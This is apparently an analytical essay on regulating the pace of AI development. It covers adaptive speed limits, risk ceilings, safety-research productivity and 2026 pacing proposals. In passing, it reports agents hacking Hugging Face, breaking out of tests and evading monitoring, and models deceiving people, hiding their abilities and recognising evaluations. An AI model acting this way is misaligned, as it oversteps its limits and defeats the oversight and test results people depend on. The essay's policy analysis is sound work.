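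Letting the firm experiment freely below the quota keeps it responsive to bad news. Because the firm is more eager than the regulator to continue, any news bad enough to make the firm stop would make the regulator stop too. A tax that increased with each step could make the firm stop when society would prefer it to continue.

The quota protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the firm is just hopeful enough to continue but a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Suppose a firm gains 1 point per level from a beneficial technology and loses 1 point per level from a harmful one. Society gains and loses the same amounts, but if the technology is harmful it also loses a tenth of the square of the level. If the firm puts the chance of benefit at 55%, it expects to gain 0.1 points from every further level, so it never stops. Society expects a gain of 0.055 points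 at level 1, but a loss of 3.5 at level 10 and 440 at level 100.

A constant tax per level would not solve this, because a slightly more optimistic firm would still continue. In the worst case for such a tax, bad news could arrive at any time but doesn't, and each quiet period gives the firm just enough confidence to continue. This is a realistic worry for a technology whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long quiet period would also precede a disaster.

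The quota's drawback is that it also stops a firm that has strong private evidence of safety. The regulator can't make an exception for that firm, since a firm with weak evidence would also claim to have strong evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the quota can move, but only when the regulator's own beliefs change. By that standard, officials should raise the limit based on test results they can check themselves, not on an AI developer's assurances.

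### The adaptive speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put learning by doing and learning by waiting into one model. It has five parts:

- The state, *θ*, is 1 if the technology is beneficial and 0 if it is harmful.
- The level in period *t*, *ℓ*ₜ, can stay the same or rise, but it can never fall.
- Society's payoff in each period, *v*(*θ*, *ℓ*), is zero at level zero. It rises with the level if the technology is beneficial and falls if it is harmful.
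- The firm's payoff is *g*(*v*), where *g* is increasing and convex and *g*(0) = 0. Convexity means that the firm feels less of the harm than society does, or enjoys more of the gain.
- The regulator's information at each level and date is *G*, and the firm's is *F*. The firm knows everything the regulator knows and possibly more. Both may learn when the level rises and when time passes.

The regulator can charge the firm an amount that depends on the levels it has chosen so far. An infinite charge is a ban.

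To find the speed limit, the regulator works out what level it would choose in each period *t* if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. That level is the cap, *c*ₜ. The adaptive speed limit, *φ*\*, charges the firm nothing if *ℓ*ₜ ≤ *c*ₜ and an infinite amount if *ℓ*ₜ > *c*ₜ. It is adaptive because each period's cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

#### The best guarantee

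The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee against everything the firm might know and want. In symbols, *φ*\* solves

max over *φ* of min over *F* and *g* of E[Σₜ *β*ᵗ⁻¹ *v*(*θ*, *ℓ*ₜ)]

where *β* is the discount factor and *ℓ*ₜ is the level that the firm chooses under the rule *φ*.

The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself. The firm might know no more than the regulator, in which case the regulator could have directly chosen any path the firm would take under any rule.

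It then shows that the speed limit always achieves at least that much. The firm can follow the cap exactly, so if it goes more slowly, it must expect to be at least as well off. Because *g* is convex, society's gain from the slower path is at least 1/*g*′(0) times the firm's gain, where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* just above zero. A slowdown that suits the firm therefore never hurts society on average. In the two-period example, a firm that privately puts the probability of safety at *p* gains 2 − 3*p* by waiting, while society gains 4 − 5*p*, which is at least as much for any *p*.

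At *q* = 0.7, the speed limit in the example forbids deployment in the first period and allows it in the second if the system proves safe. This guarantees society 0.7 points whatever the firm knows. With no rule, society is guaranteed only 0.2 points, which is what it gets when the firm knows no more than the regulator.

A tax could do better than a speed limit if the regulator knew what share of the harm the firm bears. With a charge of 0.4 points for deploying in the first period, a firm that bears half the harm would deploy early only if its private evidence put the probability above 0.8, which is the best threshold for society. Under the same charge, a firm that bears a tenth of the harm would deploy early at any probability above about 0.57. The regulator can set a speed limit without knowing the firm's share, which is a large advantage when that share is in dispute.

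#### A rule the regulator won't want to change

A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to replace it. More exactly, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining periods does at least as well for every possible *F* and *g* and better for some. The second theorem is that, with finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat two rules as the same if they differ only in charges that never affect anyone's choices.

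Any rule with the best guarantee must ban the same levels as the speed limit, and it can't charge the firm more for reaching the cap than for stopping short of it. It could charge less, to reward the firm for expanding, but when the time came the regulator would want to drop the reward, because it might lead a firm to expand after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out every such reward by working backwards from the last period, which leaves only the speed limit.

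This addresses part of what went wrong with Anthropic's policy, because a speed limit already allows for what the regulator will learn. But the theorem assumes the regulator keeps wanting what is best for society, so it gives no protection against an agency that keeps the cap low because it likes the power, or raises it because developers lobbied.

Going slowly also allows more time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule if safeguards can gradually turn a harmful technology into a beneficial one. The regulator then has to know how quickly the safeguards will work, whereas *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown.

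### What a regulator would need

The closest real proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that would let a federal testing body limit how fast capabilities grow. That body would have to meet several conditions that the theorems assume.

#### A cap it can enforce

No real penalty is infinite. In the example, a firm that is certain its system is safe gains 1 point by deploying a period early. If the regulator catches one violation in five, the fine has to be more than 5 points to deter the firm. Penalties like those in California's SB 53 would be far too small for a valuable model. The power to shut the system down would work better, if officials discover the violation in time.

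The cap would also have to cover work inside companies, since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing.

#### A starting probability

The speed limit is robust to what the firm knows, but it depends on the regulator's starting probability, the number on which experts disagree most. In the example, everyone who puts *q* below 0.8 can support the same cap, but people who put it above 0.8 can't support that cap, and the theorems don't help resolve the disagreement over *q*.

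The regulator could use minimax regret, which means picking the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice. If reasonable estimates run from 0.6 to 0.9, that shortfall is 0.5 points for waiting and 1 point for deploying, so the rule favours waiting. In this example, it does so whenever the middle of the range is below 0.8.

Whether to wait also depends on how likely the regulator is to learn the truth. Suppose the truth may not emerge after the first period, in which case society must decide with the evidence it already has. At *q* = 0.7, waiting is still better if the probability that the truth emerges is above one in six, but at *q* = 0.75 that probability has to be above one half. A regulator that is fairly confident of safety should therefore make people wait only if it has a good reason to expect an answer.

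More expert regulators would raise the guarantee. If the regulator had a perfect test before the first period, it could allow a safe system immediately and block a harmful one. At *q* = 0.7, this would be worth 1.4 points, twice what the speed limit guarantees without the test.

#### A level it can measure

Training compute is easy to count but is an unreliable measure of what a model can do. If better methods let developers do twice as much with the same compute every year, a fixed compute cap allows capabilities to double every year. Evaluations measure capabilities more directly, but a developer can run them badly and a model may hide its abilities. Officials could count users or sectors more reliably, so deployment is easier to cap than development.

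A regulator would also need to be able to tighten the measure as well as loosen it, which the regulator in the July version of the FRONTIER Act could not do.

#### No rival outside the rule

The theorems concern one regulator and one firm, but a foreign developer might deploy a similar system anyway. In the example, a harmful system yields 1 point of benefit and does 3 points of damage per period. If half of that damage would happen regardless, deploying at home adds a net loss of only 0.5 points per period, and the probability above which society should deploy immediately falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A rival's deadline for reaching some capability would complicate the choice further.

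Everyone would also learn from the rival's deployment, which is a reason to let the rival go first. Gans warns that countries may do too little of the learning themselves because each can benefit from evidence that others produce. An agreement to cap development jointly would work better than a national cap, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

### Looking back at the 2023 pause letter

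In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the proposed pause "seems premature" in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers. They add that policy action may not be warranted even now.

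The absence of harm is weak evidence that the letter was wrong at the time. In the example, society should wait at *q* = 0.7, even though there is a 70% chance that the system will turn out to be safe and the delay will look unnecessary. A fair judgment of the letter depends on what probability of safety was reasonable in early 2023 and how much people would have learned in six months.

Their point about learning is stronger. Another six months of studying GPT-4 would not have let researchers measure the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview or discover that agents would break out of a test. But much of this knowledge came from building and testing models rather than releasing them to the public. A regulator could set a lower cap on public deployment than on development, and raise the deployment cap as test results came in. This would preserve much of the learning, though developers would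 still need to contain the systems they were testing.

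## Pacing development when the value of safety research is unknown

Slowing AI development gives people more time to make it safe, but nobody knows how much a month of research would improve safety. In late 2026, AI companies and outside groups proposed slowdowns ranging from two weeks to many years, and the choice between them depends largely on this. The SAFE AI Act proposes giving a regulator the power to limit capability growth, but the regulator would have to set the limit before learning how much the research helps.

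### The delays on offer

In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", automated AI development. The AI Futures Project responded a week later, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested rules that one country could adopt alone. The group's four main options were:

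- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a lag on the models that companies may use for AI research, such as nine months
- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, such as 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed pacing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He worries that a similar group of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, democratic countries to agree on limits, and the United States to seek coordination with China.

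Amodei thinks pausing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) from models that weak. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act independently and sometimes deceive people, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

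In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but proposes legislation that includes a speed limit. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

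*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay is at least six weeks and that no incident prompted it. The company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

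### What the delays would achieve

Using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can presumably use any better methods it finds once training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

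The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to each model that advances the frontier. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The AI Futures Project now prefers to limit compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, have auditors check the figures, and move most of their compute away from capabilities research. The table gives the group's rough estimates for each measure.

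| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an explosive speed-up in AI progress |

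Only the compute cap comes close to the year or two that Amodei says would be valuable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he wants the car to stop.

But a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If their work is productive, the risk could fall by more than a delay of 2 to 3 days suggests.

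### State hazard and step hazard

The adaptive speed limits discussed earlier deal with uncertainty about whether a technology is dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (not to be confused with Gans) instead asks what a regulator can promise when it doesn't know how productive safety research is. His model begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The catastrophe he considers is an irreversible loss of human control.

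Gan separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from running the current model and builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody knows. It depends on how far capabilities advance, regardless of how long that takes. A slower pace therefore adds state hazard and leaves total step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to make the models safer.

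Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, *S*, that reduces both hazards for every later model. Let *F* be capability, which rises from 0 to 1, and *F*′ the speed at which it rises. The hazard in any month is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is state hazard and *k* is step hazard per unit of capability gained. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

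The company divides its compute, *K*, between customers, capability research (a share *x*) and safety research (a share *s*). In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and capability and safety knowledge grow at the monthly rates

*F*′ = *φ*(*F*) × √(*xK*)

*S*′ = *a* × 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s*/0.05)]

where *φ* captures AI's help with research, which makes it ten times as fast by the end. Safety research normally gets 5% of compute. If it gets all of it, learning speeds up only about 2.7 times, because extra compute brings diminishing returns and half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute.

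The unknown is *a*, the productivity of safety research. Gan scales it so that *a* = 1 is the value he fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. At that value, a month of normal safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

### A risk ceiling and a rival's deadline

The regulator in the model wants to keep the hazard in every month within a risk ceiling. It also wants to meet a deadline, because a rival could take the lead if development slows too much. The AI Futures Project expects that a rival could catch up in about a year if the leading country stopped improving its models, so Gan allows each capability milestone to arrive up to 12 months late.

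At full speed, development takes 18 months in the scenario, so the deadline allows 30. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A hazard above 1 means that a catastrophe would come in less than a month on average.)

Reducing the hazard 57-fold takes about 5.84 halvings. If all compute goes to safety research and *a* = 1, *S* grows by about 0.236 a month and each halving takes 2.94 months. The regulator therefore needs at least 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months of safety work. In general, the minimum time is

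*T* = ln(*h*(1)/*c*) / (0.236 × *a*)

where *c* is the ceiling. This fits into 30 months only if *a* is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. If the regulator can't rule out a lower productivity, it can't guarantee both promises under any policy.

The calculation is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the final model. Halving the ceiling requires halving the hazard once more, which raises the minimum time to only about 20 months and the minimum productivity to only 0.67.

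The ceiling is also a weak guarantee by itself. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than the 75% the scenario assumes for full-speed development without a ceiling. A cap on total hazard would limit the probability directly, but the same deadline would apply.

### Where the numbers come from

The scenario takes its main inputs from the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project: the 18-month period, the 75% chance of catastrophe and the year of allowable delay. The group also judged that a system of outside risk assessment could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan represented that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve the same reduction.

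A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. If safety research during the pause removes 8.3% of the remaining later hazard each month, 35.6% of that hazard, or 0.493, remains after a year. Waiting adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40%. The 8.3% rate is fitted, so it only reflects the group's opinion about outside assessment, and nobody has checked it against the results of actual safety research.

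Others think the danger is smaller. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. He notes that his productivity limits stay the same if the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger, but a regulator might keep the same ceiling. If the full-speed risk were 10% and nothing else in the model changed, the minimum safety work would fall to about 6 months and the minimum productivity to 0.21. The 0.57 figure should persuade only people who accept the high estimate of danger or want a much tighter ceiling.

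### Learning first, then catching up

Gan also describes a policy, which he calls learn-then-replay, that would keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research and does not improve its models. It then follows the original development path a year late.

This works because compute quadruples during the year. At full speed, capability research would have used half of the company's compute. A year later, the same amount of research takes only 12.5%, leaving 87.5% for safety research. Every milestone arrives exactly 12 months later than it would at full speed, which just meets the deadline.

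The policy stays within the ceiling if *a* is at least 0.69. That is 21% higher than the minimum of 0.57, mostly because developing the final model adds step hazard, which requires another halving. At 0.69, the stock of safety knowledge grows by 1.96 in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, and the total of 4.74 is just enough. When *a* is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't establish whether any policy would work.

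At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. It also gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The loss would feel larger than that because customers would receive no service for the first 30 months. The model leaves out the possibility that a company without customer revenue couldn't pay for the growing compute the plan requires.

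Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss from the policy. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the company could learn for 7.5 months and then divide its compute between customers, safety and capabilities. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1%, again with an 8% risk of catastrophe if productivity were exactly at the fitted value. The full 12-month plan would leave a 2% risk at that productivity, so part of this reduction comes from accepting more risk.

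### How the four options compare

A risk ceiling keeps risk steady, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The version Gan simulated would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as the fitted estimate, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project's other three options fix the use of compute or the choice of research model, so the delay is predictable but the risk depends on how well safety research works.

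Gan adjusted each option to use about a year of delay at the fitted productivity, which lengthened the lag on research models from nine months to 21, and then compared them. He also tested them under ten assumptions about how safety research works. The table shows the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| Option | If safety research achieves nothing | Across ten assumptions |
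|---|---|---|
| Pause | Falls by 5 if it starts at once | Falls by 21 to 68 if the freed compute goes to safety |
| Minimum compute shares | Rises by 5 | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Lag on research models | Rises by 17 | Between a rise of 12 and a fall of 36 |
| Monthly risk cap | Development stops at the cap | Between a rise of 24 and a fall of 74 |

The lag does badly because it slows research most near the end, so the company spends more time with its most dangerous models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a lag of this kind. It is probably too short to do much harm, but the result is a reason to be cautious about extending it without also increasing safety research.

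The early pause reduces risk even if researchers learn nothing, because compute keeps growing. The company resumes with more chips and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that doubling the speed only doubles the step hazard per month. If rapid progress is more dangerous than that, as people who worry about unused compute expect, the pause could increase risk.

### Whether to pause early or late

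The value of a month's pause depends on the danger still ahead and the danger of standing still. If the company later resumes the same development path, a short pause reduces total hazard each month by

*mA* − *w*

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the hazard still to come, and *w* is the current model's monthly hazard. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. By month 15.9, it is negative. Little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and keeping a powerful model running is itself dangerous.

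We can use this formula to compare Anthropic's delay with a real stop. If a company stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start and kept doing normal safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 71%. A delay of 2 to 3 days would reduce it by about a quarter of a percentage point.

A common objection to pausing early is that useful safety research needs stronger models. Amodei made this argument about a pause in 2023, and it could also apply to one now. Gan finds that higher research productivity later is not enough to justify waiting. Even if productivity tripled over the period, an immediate 12-month pause would still be best, because it protects against more of the danger ahead. If half of early safety knowledge also became useless for the strongest models, the best time to start the pause would be about month 9.

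The table gives the probability of catastrophe for a 12-month pause in which freed research compute goes to safety. Gan's equations give the 24% figure for waiting when early knowledge keeps its value.

| How safety research works | Pause at once | Pause at month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity; knowledge keeps its value | 15% | 24% |
| Productivity triples; half of early knowledge fades | 30% | 27% |

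Minimax regret favours pausing early, even though that isn't best in both cases, because pausing too early loses 3 percentage points and pausing too late loses 9. The result could change if researchers could learn almost nothing about later models from today's, but Amodei calls current models a gold mine of insight.

A strict monthly cap can prevent a company from pausing at the best time. In the case where early knowledge fades, a cap of 0.15 a month would rule out pauses before month 13.5, because a year of early research would not protect the final models well enough. Waiting until then would meet the cap in every month but leave the overall probability of catastrophe about 5 percentage points higher than pausing at month 9.

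### A hazard nobody can measure

Assessors have no accepted way to tell whether a company is creating a 1% or a 0.01% risk of catastrophe each month. This is a serious objection to the cap, and the AI Futures Project now doubts that pacing should depend on companies proving their models safe. Assessors could check compute shares more easily, but they would still have to decide whether each experiment counts as safety or capabilities research, and companies would have a reason to label as much of their work as possible "safety".

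OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on how well a pretrained model predicts text, along with other measurements. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's figures and called the text-prediction measure an excellent research tool that has drawbacks as a basis for limits. The measure ignores the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code.

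*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could manipulate the perplexity measure. For example, they could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Even a perfect version of this test would measure capability, so a regulator would still not know how much safety research had reduced the danger.

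### A rival that reacts

Gan treats the deadline as fixed, but a real rival would respond. If the rival needed only 6 months to catch up, the regulator would have 24 months in total and the minimum productivity would rise from 0.57 to 0.72. If the rival needed 18 months, the minimum would fall to 0.48. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. That would extend the deadline, unless China responded by investing more.

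*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) calls it a blunder to stop development and later resume from a worse position. Leicht is more open to adjusting the speed of development, but complains that nobody has defined how this would work. The objection to stopping is strongest for a company that pauses alone, since its American competitors may be only a few months behind. A national rule would remove that problem, but the government would still have to worry about foreign rivals.

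Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but says Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small. In Gan's terms, Amodei assumes that safety research is productive, while Lifland, who expects the work to take many years, assumes that it is not.

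### The measurement that would matter most

A regulator deciding how long to slow development should most want to know how much hazard a month of safety research removes and how much of that protection carries over to stronger models. Gan reaches a similar conclusion, and his limits can serve as a target for researchers. If normal safety research removes less than about 4.8% of later hazard per month, the regulator can't keep both promises. If it removes more than about 5.8%, learn-then-replay will work, provided that early knowledge keeps its value.

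Researchers cannot observe the hazard itself, so they would need a substitute measure. They could count how often a company's agents evade monitoring or attack targets they were not asked to attack, do a fixed amount of safety research, and count again. They could then apply the same methods to the next model to see how much protection was left. Over a year, the two limits correspond to reductions of about 45% and 51%, which would be hard to tell apart. The methods could also look more effective than they are if models recognise the tests.

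A rough estimate would still be useful because the plausible values are far apart. If safety research removes about 8% of the hazard a month, a year of delay could be enough under the scenario's assumptions. At 2% a month, meeting the ceiling would take at least six years, even with all compute devoted to safety. No American lead would last that long, so the government would need an agreement with its rivals before it could promise to stay below the ceiling.
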